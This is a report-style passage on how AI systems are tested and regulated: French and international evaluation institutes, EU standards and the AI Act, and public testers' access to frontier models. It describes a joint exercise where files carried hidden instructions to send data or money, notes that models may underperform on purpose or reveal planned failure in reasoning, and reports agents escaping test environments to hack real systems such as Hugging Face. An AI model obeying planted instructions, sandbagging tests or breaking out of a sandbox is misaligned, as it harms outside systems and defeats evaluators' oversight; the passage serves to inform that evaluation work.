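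The *AI Assessment Catalogue* places three of the tools at levels 6 to 8 on the technology readiness scale and Legal KG-RAG at levels 5 to 7. All four are much more mature than TADkit, which IRT SystemX reported as a proof of concept. Only FAIRGAME is already open source, though LIST plans to release MLA-BiTe and MLA-Reject. Every listed tool comes from one institute, so the network's sites do not yet share many tools.

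### When the model changes after the test

Because the bank rents its language model, an update by the developer can make any of these test results out of date, sometimes without the bank knowing.

Fraunhofer's method makes some allowance for this. Its catalog has a risk area for changes during operation, called "control of dynamics", under fairness, transparency and reliability. The repeatability check from metrology can also help detect such changes. If the bank asks the same 1,000 questions every week and the model has not changed, the gap between two scores should have a standard error of no more than about 1.1 points. A fall from 94% to 91% would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the bank would have good reason to ask the developer what had changed.

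Weekly checks are much worse at catching rare failures. Suppose an update makes one leak attack in a thousand succeed where none did before. A weekly check with 300 attacks would miss the change 74% of the time, since 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74. Repeating all 3,000 attacks would miss it only 5% of the time, but that is a lot of testing to run every week.

A contract can oblige the developer to keep a model version available and give notice before replacing it. The bank could also host an open-weight model, which nobody else can change, though its capabilities would be somewhat older. Some of the evidence remains valid after an update. The database restriction protects balances whichever model the bank uses, while the 94% score applies only to the model the laboratory tested. A bank that expects frequent updates should therefore rely more on safeguards around the model than on the model's good behaviour.

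A government has to test the model itself to find out whether it would help a stranger attack a power station, because no safeguard at the bank can show this.

### INESIA

France gave this work to four existing organisations. INESIA, which the government inaugurated on 31 January 2025, brings together researchers and engineers from LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a government team with technical expertise in digital regulation. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it jointly. LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of models, securing advanced models and supporting regulation.

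The institute presented its work at a scientific day on 7 December 2026. According to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, the programme covers four areas: cybersecurity, AI agents, sensitive biological and chemical knowledge, and the positions models take on narratives in public debate. The results are meant to support the AI Act and help the state respond to national security risks. The work on public debate reflects French concern about foreign information manipulation, which the state also tries to detect and describe.

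ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity to go with the event. On the same day, these three and the data protection authority CNIL released PANAME, an open-source library that tests whether a model has retained personal data. In *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*, Lausson (2026) recalls that asking ChatGPT to keep repeating the word "poem" was once enough to make it reproduce such data. PANAME is also relevant to the bank if the bank tunes a model on customers' letters.

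For 2027, INESIA plans to strengthen its evaluation methods, develop French expertise in adversarial testing, follow the diagnosis of AI incidents and work more closely with foreign institutes. Inria has a separate €13.5 million research programme. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) describes it as a way to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. France 2030 funds the programme and also supported the preparation of the European Trustworthy AI Association.

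La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that ANSSI has already received many requests to assess products containing AI, and that in August it sought an outside contractor to check its approach to future evaluations. This suggests that the agency had not settled its method, though a careful laboratory would also seek a second opinion even if its method were settled.

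France has political reasons to invest in AI testing. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and hoping to gain influence through AI safety. *AI and Cybersecurity*, by CIANum, the French advisory council on AI and digital technology, calls for a European network of public and private evaluators around INESIA and leading European AI laboratories. The plan alone would not give INESIA access to most of the models that worry security agencies, because those laboratories do not build them.

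The best-documented French tests of general-purpose models are joint exercises with other governments. France took part in one that compared how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A later exercise tested agents, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its method in detail.

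One part of that exercise used 158 tasks, half about fraud and half about leaks of sensitive information, in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the agent had to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. An agent failed if it obeyed the hidden instruction or refused the harmless task. The second rule prevents a useless agent from getting a perfect safety score. France contributed 13 of the fraud tasks from AgentDojo, a public collection. Singapore ran the main tests on Project Moonshot, and France and South Korea each ran its own variation.

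The agents used two models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one. Seah and colleagues do not name them, because the aim was to improve test methods rather than rank models. Testers can run such tasks on a closed model through its developer's ordinary paid service, so the exercise is not evidence of special access. ANSSI also names no models in its account of the December event and mentions no agreement with a developer. French evaluators have therefore tested at least one closed model, but neither account shows that a frontier lab has let INESIA test a model before release or examine its weights.

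## How standards bodies turn test methods into requirements

A company has to act on a test result only if a law, a contract or a regulator requires it. In the European Union, the usual link between a test method and the law is a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards.

The AI Act leaves many details to the committee. High-risk systems, such as software for hiring or law enforcement, must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify how to measure accuracy or how much is enough.

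### From a research metric to a draft standard

Two testers can use the same well-known metric and still get different results. Suppose a program marks suspected fractures on X-rays by drawing boxes around them. A tester compares each box with one that a radiologist drew, using a measure called intersection over union:

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

If the IoU reaches a chosen threshold, the tester counts the fracture as found. The F1 score then summarises the results:

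F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of fractures found, FP the number of boxes that match no fracture, and FN the number of fractures missed. Say the X-rays show 100 fractures and the program draws 100 boxes, of which 90 reach an IoU of 0.5 but only 70 reach 0.75. The F1 score is 0.90 with the lower threshold and 0.70 with the higher one. A hospital that compared two products by their published F1 scores could easily buy the worse one.

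CEN's draft standard prEN 18281, *Artificial Intelligence*, is meant to prevent this. It defines about 40 metrics for computer vision, with formulas, and lists the details that testers must report so that others can compare and repeat the measurement. For object detection, these include how they match predicted boxes with the correct ones. The standard also covers special cases, such as when a formula would divide by zero. This happens with F1 when the pictures contain no fractures and the program correctly finds none.

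The draft covers how to measure accuracy but does not set a passing score. According to its scope section, the interpretation of a score depends on where the system is used and the consequences of an error, and a good score does not guarantee stable performance elsewhere.

### Enquiry, vote and citation

A proposal for a European standard normally comes through a national standards body. If the committee accepts it, a working group of experts writes a draft. The computer vision project started on 20 November 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

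The draft then goes to public enquiry. National bodies from 34 countries, including Britain, collect comments and vote. DIN, Germany's national body, took comments on the computer vision draft from 10 April to 10 June 2026. The working group revises the text in response, and the national bodies usually vote again on the final version.

The computer vision standard has not reached the later steps, so they are easier to follow in EN 18286, a quality management standard that JTC 21 started at almost the same time.

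| Step | Computer vision (prEN 18281) | Quality management (EN 18286) |
|---|---|---|
| Project start in DIN's records | 20 November 2024 | 3 December 2024 |
| Public enquiry | Opened 19 March 2026 | 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 |
| Close of formal vote | Pending | 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption or publication | Forecast for 3 March 2027 | Adopted 12 July 2026 |
| Citation by the EU | Pending | 14 October 2026 |

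Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates for EN 18286. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, gives the adoption and citation dates.

Publishing a standard has no legal effect on its own. The European Commission explained the remaining steps in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Commission officials check the finished standard against the law and a list of criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under those criteria, the text must leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests must be reproducible. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

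From then on, following the standard brings a legal presumption of conformity. A company may comply another way, but it must then show that its method is good enough. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

The Commission had already tried out its criteria in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI Act drafts. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Rejecting the standards at the end would have caused a longer delay, but the early review still meant more rewriting for a committee that was already late.

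### One standard cited, the rest late

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard the EU had cited as of 21 October 2026. All the others were still in development. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025.

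In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an exceptional package of measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the end of 2026. The computer vision standard is forecast for two months after that, almost two years after the original deadline.

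The law firm CMS reports that the package also cut the number of stages before publication, and that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because a standard that a few people finish in a hurry is more likely to contain requirements that small manufacturers can't meet or that large companies can meet too easily. But the delay was also harming companies, which were preparing for a law without knowing how to comply with it.

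EU legislators responded to the delay by postponing the rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, names the late standards as one reason compliance had been more burdensome than expected. The rules for uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

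Without the postponement, the rules for hiring software would have applied ten weeks before the EU cited its first AI standard. The new timetable is still fairly tight. If CEN publishes the computer vision standard in March 2027 and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies with systems due in December will have about six months to apply it. The postponement also means that job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against biased software.

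### Checking an organisation or measuring a system

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, the only standard that the EU has cited, as a framework for governance, documentation and control over an AI system's life cycle. The standard does not specify how to measure anything about a system. It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including procedures for testing. Following the standard gives no presumption that a system is accurate, because a different article covers accuracy.

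An assessor checking the maker of the X-ray software against EN 18286 would ask who approves a new version, what tests the company runs first, and what the company does when a hospital reports a missed fracture. An assessor using prEN 18281 would run the software on labelled X-rays and calculate a score. A company with an accurate product could still fail the EN 18286 check if it has no plan for handling an update that breaks the software.

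Many companies already know ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI. The Commission considered using it for Article 17 but decided against it because the standard and the Act have different aims and concepts of risk. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If a recruitment firm's software rejects qualified women, the firm might rate the risk to its objectives as low because nobody is likely to sue, but under the Act the harm to the women counts either way.

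An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity. Much of the work will carry over, since both standards require documented procedures and named responsibilities, but the company will have to redo its risk analysis.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, had to comply with their part of the AI Act from 2 August 2025. No standard could have been ready by then, so the Act lets them use a code of practice to show compliance until standards exist. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission had not yet requested standards for these models by October 2026.

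Independent experts drafted the code in a little over nine months, with comments from companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it in July 2025. That is much faster than any of the JTC 21 standards. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but it has less legal force because only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. Companies can also decline to sign it, as Meta did.

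The code's chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Providers must assess at least four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. Their evaluations have to meet several conditions:

- The methods must be at least state of the art. They can include question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps a human novice.
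- The results must be reproducible, and must say something about how the model would behave outside the test.
- Testers must try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and must allow for the possibility that the model underperforms on purpose.
- Independent outside evaluators must take part, unless the provider shows that the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or cannot find anyone qualified.

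Under the code, each provider defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable. The code does not name a benchmark or set a pass mark, so a provider could choose easy tests and generous limits, much as the bank could under Fraunhofer's AI Assessment Catalog. Unlike the bank, the provider has to justify its choices to the Commission, which can test models itself and fine the provider.

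The code also requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring risks, and to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This matters for evaluations because an internal team that gets a new model two days before release can do little testing, however good its methods are.

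### Voluntary guidance from NIST and the international network

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is closer to a management standard than to a test method. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Under "measure", an organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has identified, tests the system before and during use, and records the risks it cannot measure.

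NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 on automated benchmarks for language models covers choosing a benchmark that fits the test's purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. For example, a company that wants to know whether a model can answer questions about fees should not rely on a benchmark of school mathematics, and should report the settings it used. A companion document distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its likely accuracy on other questions of the same kind. The second figure is less certain but is usually the one a buyer needs.

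Voluntary guidance can become binding. A government department can write it into a contract, or a court may ask whether a careful company would have followed it. NIST can change its guidance without a vote by 34 countries, which helps when models change quickly.

Government institutes from several countries coordinate their methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name about a year later. Its members include the UK, the US, France, the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. They run joint tests, such as the one with agents in nine languages, to find where their methods give different results.

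UK AISI's account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul describes both the practice members have agreed on and the questions that remain open. The network's joint guidance is not binding, even on members, but it may still be useful to standards committees, which can only standardise what enough experts accept. When institutes with different systems and political priorities agree on a practice, a committee has good reason to consider it, and a list of open questions may stop the committee from standardising a method too early.

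### Who writes the standards

Critics argue that large companies write the rules they will have to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

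The two figures may conflict less than they seem to. A self-employed consultant could count as a consultancy in the first and as an independent in the second, and the Commission's reply does not define the term or say how many experts answered the survey. Official records cannot settle the matter, because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The records therefore also cannot be used to count how many experts come from public institutes such as LNE or Fraunhofer.

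Head counts are a rough guide to influence because national bodies cast the votes, while the experts who attend every meeting and propose wording shape the text. A large company can pay someone to do that for years. The EU tries to compensate with grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. The grants cover all their standards work, including toys and lifts as well as AI.

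The grants seem to give their recipients some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in all the committee's working groups. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply the rules it uses for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. That is a good reason to let companies take part, but it does not explain why their employees' affiliations should stay private. On that point, the Commission argues that CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose drafts and minutes have commercial value.

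In November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission. Its *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) accepts that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encourages it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Outsiders can now read the drafts that reach public enquiry. Before drafts reached that stage, the AI Standards Hub notes, anyone who wanted a clear picture had to attend committee meetings or rely on minutes and draft work programmes.

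Public institutes can also influence standards by supplying text and test data. Since 2025 NIST has been writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it prepares with public comments and then hands to standards bodies. This lets people who can't take part in years of meetings comment early, when changes are easiest. The standards body can still rewrite the whole draft.

### Standards take years, models change in months

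ISO/IEC 23282, the standard for evaluating language systems, shows how slow the process can be. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the project was approved on 22 November 2023. DIN opened the German public enquiry on 4 September 2026, more than two and a half years later. By comparison, the developers of Inspect released a new version every few days in October 2026.

The delay matters more when a standard's contents go out of date quickly. Researchers have used the F1 score since the 1970s, and it will probably still be useful in 2030. But the computer vision draft also includes the Inception Score, which researchers introduced in 2016 to evaluate generated images. It relies on an older image classifier trained to recognise 1,000 categories of everyday photographs, so it is poorly suited to evaluating artificial X-rays. A list of hacking tasks would go out of date even faster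 than the Inception Score.

Defenders of standards reply that a standard can stay general and refer to tests that somebody else updates. A clause might require a provider to test for cyber risks before each release, using the current version of a public institute's test collection. The clause could stay the same for ten years while the institute replaced the tests every few months.

When one standard refers to another document, the latest edition applies unless the reference includes a date, in which case only that edition applies. The computer vision draft lists one document whose content is binding, an ISO specification on measuring classification, and dates the reference to 2022. If ISO improves the specification, testers will have to use the old edition until CEN revises its standard.

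There is a good legal reason for caution. A company that follows a cited standard gets the presumption of conformity because the Commission has checked the text. With an undated reference, a new test could have the same legal effect without a check. If an institute replaced a hard set of tasks with an easier one by mistake, every company that passed would get the presumption. The Commission could cite each new edition separately, but it would need to review tests much faster than it has reviewed standards.

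The code of practice avoids the problem by requiring "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a phrase whose meaning changes as methods improve. It can do this because it offers no presumption of conformity. This leaves everyone with less certainty, since a provider and the Commission may disagree about what the state of the art is. For fracture detectors and similar products, where good metrics last for years, a slow standard is still worth having. For frontier models, a general duty to run current tests seems more realistic, provided that public institutes can keep those tests up to date, which requires trying them on the newest models.

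## How public testers get access to frontier models

A public institute usually needs the developer's consent to test a frontier model before release. In September 2026, the White House added another obstacle by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them.

### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Suppose an institute builds 50 tasks on a mock network to test whether a new model could break into a power company. The conclusions it can draw from the results depend on its access to the model.

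| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The same product as any customer | What the product does when people use it in the ways tested |
| Early access | The model before release, often black-box | The same, while the developer can still change the model |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that refuses less, with filters weakened or off | What somebody who got past the safeguards could do |
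| Reasoning traces | The text the model produces while working on a task | Whether that text contains signs of suspicion or deliberate failure |
| Fine-tuning | Permission to train the model further | How much skill a little training can bring out |
| Weights | The model itself, on the tester's own computers | Which internal activity affects behaviour, as far as current methods can tell |

Developers can grant different kinds of access in almost any combination. A tester might get early access to a model with reduced safeguards but never see its reasoning.

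Suppose an institute tests a model on 50 tasks through the public interface, and the model solves 5, fails 15 and refuses 30. Refusals can hide skill, so the institute would learn more by testing a version with reduced safeguards. If that version solves 25 tasks, the model is far more capable than the first test suggested. The institute needs both results, because the higher one does not describe what an ordinary customer would get.

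UK AISI ran tests of the second kind in July 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only approved organisations can use. It turned off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access. These conditions make the results hard to apply to normal customer use, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out. They also made the tests riskier, and some agents acted on real systems outside the exercise.

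Early access is valuable mainly because the developer can still fix what the testers find, but testers often have little time. If an institute wants an agent to attempt each of 50 tasks five times, it needs 250 runs. If each run takes a day and the institute can do 20 at a time, the full set takes 12.5 days. An institute that gets the model five days before release can finish only 100 runs, or two attempts per task.

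Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who can read the full reasoning might find a remark that the power company in the test looks fake, or a plan to fail the task on purpose, and either would be a strong reason to distrust a low score. Finding nothing suspicious is weaker evidence that the score is accurate, because a model's behaviour can depend on things that never appear in the text.

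Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on chosen examples. Suppose a model solves 10 network intrusion tasks at first, then 30 after training on a few dozen worked examples from other networks. A few dozen examples could hardly teach intrusion from scratch, so the model probably had most of the skill already. If it still solves only 10, the institute has better grounds for saying the skill is missing. Anyone who stole the weights could do the same training, so the fine-tuned score is also the one to use when judging how much damage a theft could do.

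An institute that has a model's weights can use white-box methods and repeat its tests years later, even if the developer withdraws the model. Public testers mostly have this access only to open-weight models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, runs Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers and has not asked their developers for special access.

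The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define it. Charnock (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposes three levels that could fill the gap. Each combines access to the model with information about it:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information.
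- AL2 is grey-box access, which lies between black-box and white-box, with substantial information.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information.

Charnock argues that wider access can reduce false negatives, the cases where a test misses a dangerous ability. For example, if one new model in five could break into a power company, and a black-box test catches 60% of those without raising any false alarms, then about 9% of the models that pass (0.08/0.88) are still dangerous. If wider access raises the catch rate to 90%, that share falls to about 2.4%. Wider access also increases the security risk and creates more work for the developer and the evaluators.

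### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI date from May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the older partnerships were "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and CAISI convenes a group of them called the TRAINS Taskforce. The announcement does not mention reasoning traces, fine-tuning or weights, so it is unclear whether CAISI has access to any of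 these.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. An evaluator could then use secret knowledge, such as a real weakness in the power grid, to design a more realistic task, but outsiders can't check the result.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that developers do share their models with CAISI. But the total includes evaluations done after release, and NIST does not say how many were done early enough to affect a launch.

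American developers may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary process for sharing models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order included a promise not to turn the process into a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Later that month OpenAI executives said the process did not exist yet.

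The government was intervening in model releases anyway. The White House had just asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). A developer can still decline to work with CAISI, but it would be refusing a government that has shown it can delay sales of its models.

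In August, officials met technology leaders to settle a security review for advanced models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review will cover only closed models. Leaving out open-weight models seems backwards for security because, although anyone can test them after release, nobody can recall them if a test goes badly.

### UK AISI's reliance on goodwill

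UK AISI would need legislation to gain the power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Even without it, the institute has had unusually good access. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that the institute received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. AISI also reports privileged access to how companies develop their models, which it uses to support their safety decisions.

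*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) summarises details Anthropic gave in September 2025 about government researchers' access to its systems. The researchers received systems at several stages of development, configurations that Anthropic never released, and internal security information. They tried to get around early safeguards and worked with data from the classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic used what they found to change its defences. This access looks closest to AL2 on Charnock's scale and is much more than a customer gets.

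UK AISI's reputation also helped it get access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, writes that UK AISI was the only body outside the US with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026.

### The dispute of September and October 2026

In June 2026 the US used export controls to temporarily bar foreign users from Mythos 5 and its more widely available counterpart, Fable 5. The Commerce Department was worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). UK AISI was still able to test Mythos 5 in late July.

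Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Kelly (2026) recounts in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the Financial Times found the company had not given the model to UK AISI first, although similar American organisations had received it. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It added that it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

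British officials privately worried that American companies were turning protectionist. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports fears that only Washington would review frontier models. In public, the government avoided criticising Anthropic. The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI continued to work closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. A spokesperson said of the risks, "No country can tackle them alone" (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

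A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the day after Politico published it.

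The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. A model that can find flaws in software could find them in American government systems, so patching those systems first makes some sense. The senior official also gave a blunter reason, "because they're American companies", and called the request standing policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra three weeks earlier, so the policy was either newer than the official suggested or allowed British tests once the American review was over.

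The number of models UK AISI missed is less clear. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and Mythos 5.1 is the well-documented case. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed withholding them.

The Telegraph then reported on 11 October that the US had reversed course and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Reuters repeated the report in a story that The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but received no immediate reply from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. The public evidence for the reversal therefore comes mainly from one newspaper.

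Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The real gap was probably longer, since Mythos 5.1 had launched 40 days before the reversal became public. UK AISI could test such a model later, but too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch. The reversal also left developers free to decide whether to share their models.

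### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The EU has a legal route to access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to judge whether the provider follows the rules. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

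For such an evaluation, the Commission can request access to a model through its interface or by other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers are less useful before a release. The Act exempts research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market, so the Commission probably can't demand a model in the weeks before release, when UK AISI does much of its most valuable work. A model that a company offers only to American organisations may not count as being on the European market either. The Commission could respond that Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released more widely.

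On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents left their test environments and hacked other systems. In one case, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. The companies may argue that the research exemption covers such tests, so the investigations could clarify how far the Commission's powers go.

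### How ENISA got Mythos 5

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September 2026. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed this on 10 September and added that ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

ENISA waited months for access to Anthropic's Mythos. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (Euronews, 2026) puts the delay at three months from the model's release to selected partners. *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) counts five months from April, when Anthropic announced what Mythos could do. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission to demand access for ENISA. Anthropic agreed in principle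 in June and provided access in September. ENISA got access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release.

Levy's description of the tests as one of the first uses of the AI Act, under Article 55, is doubtful. Article 55 lists providers' duties, such as evaluating their own models, and the Act gives its powers over those providers to the Commission, not to ENISA. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which sounds like a negotiation. The law may have helped indirectly, because Anthropic knew that the Commission would soon be able to demand access. The Commission has not said whether pressure played a part.

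### What national institutes and IRTs gain

The Act gives INESIA, LNE and other national institutes no right to demand access to a general-purpose model. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for these models. But it may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so specialists from LNE or Fraunhofer could examine a closed model that their institute could not have obtained on its own.

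National regulators have an indirect route as well. If a regulator can't finish investigating hiring software, for example, because it lacks information about the closed model the software is built on, it can ask the Commission to help get it. A national institute hired by the regulator to test the software might see some of that information too.

IRTs gain the least from the Act because they have no part in enforcing it. SystemX can't use it to inspect the internals of an OpenAI model. Its industrial partners are slightly better off, because providers of general-purpose models must document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Engineers building a chatbot on a closed model could use that documentation to decide what to test.

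### Whether access should depend on goodwill

Narayan has defended voluntary testing without ruling out legislation, and his main evidence is that UK AISI already receives the leading models. NIST makes a similar case for CAISI's agreements, saying they are flexible enough to keep up with rapid advances in AI. The record of UK AISI and ENISA up to mid-September 2026 gives this view some support.

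| Model | UK AISI, through voluntary cooperation | ENISA, in a bloc with legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (selected partners from June) | Tested it in July | Started testing in September |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Tested it before release | Got it about a week after release |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release | No access |

UK AISI got access faster in both cases where the two bodies received the model. It also has closer relationships with the companies, and perhaps more staff who can do this work. The table doesn't show how quickly a formal demand would succeed, because ENISA seems to have negotiated its access and the Commission's powers began only in August.

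Developers acting out of goodwill may also share information that would be hard to compel. A law can oblige a developer to hand over a model, but it can't easily make the developer's engineers say which safeguard they trust least. Knowing that can save a lot of time for testers who have five days.

Critics answer that an institute can't base its work on access that others can withdraw. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. The Next Web quotes both. If Brundage is right, withholding models from UK AISI leaves more of the testing to the institute with less capacity.

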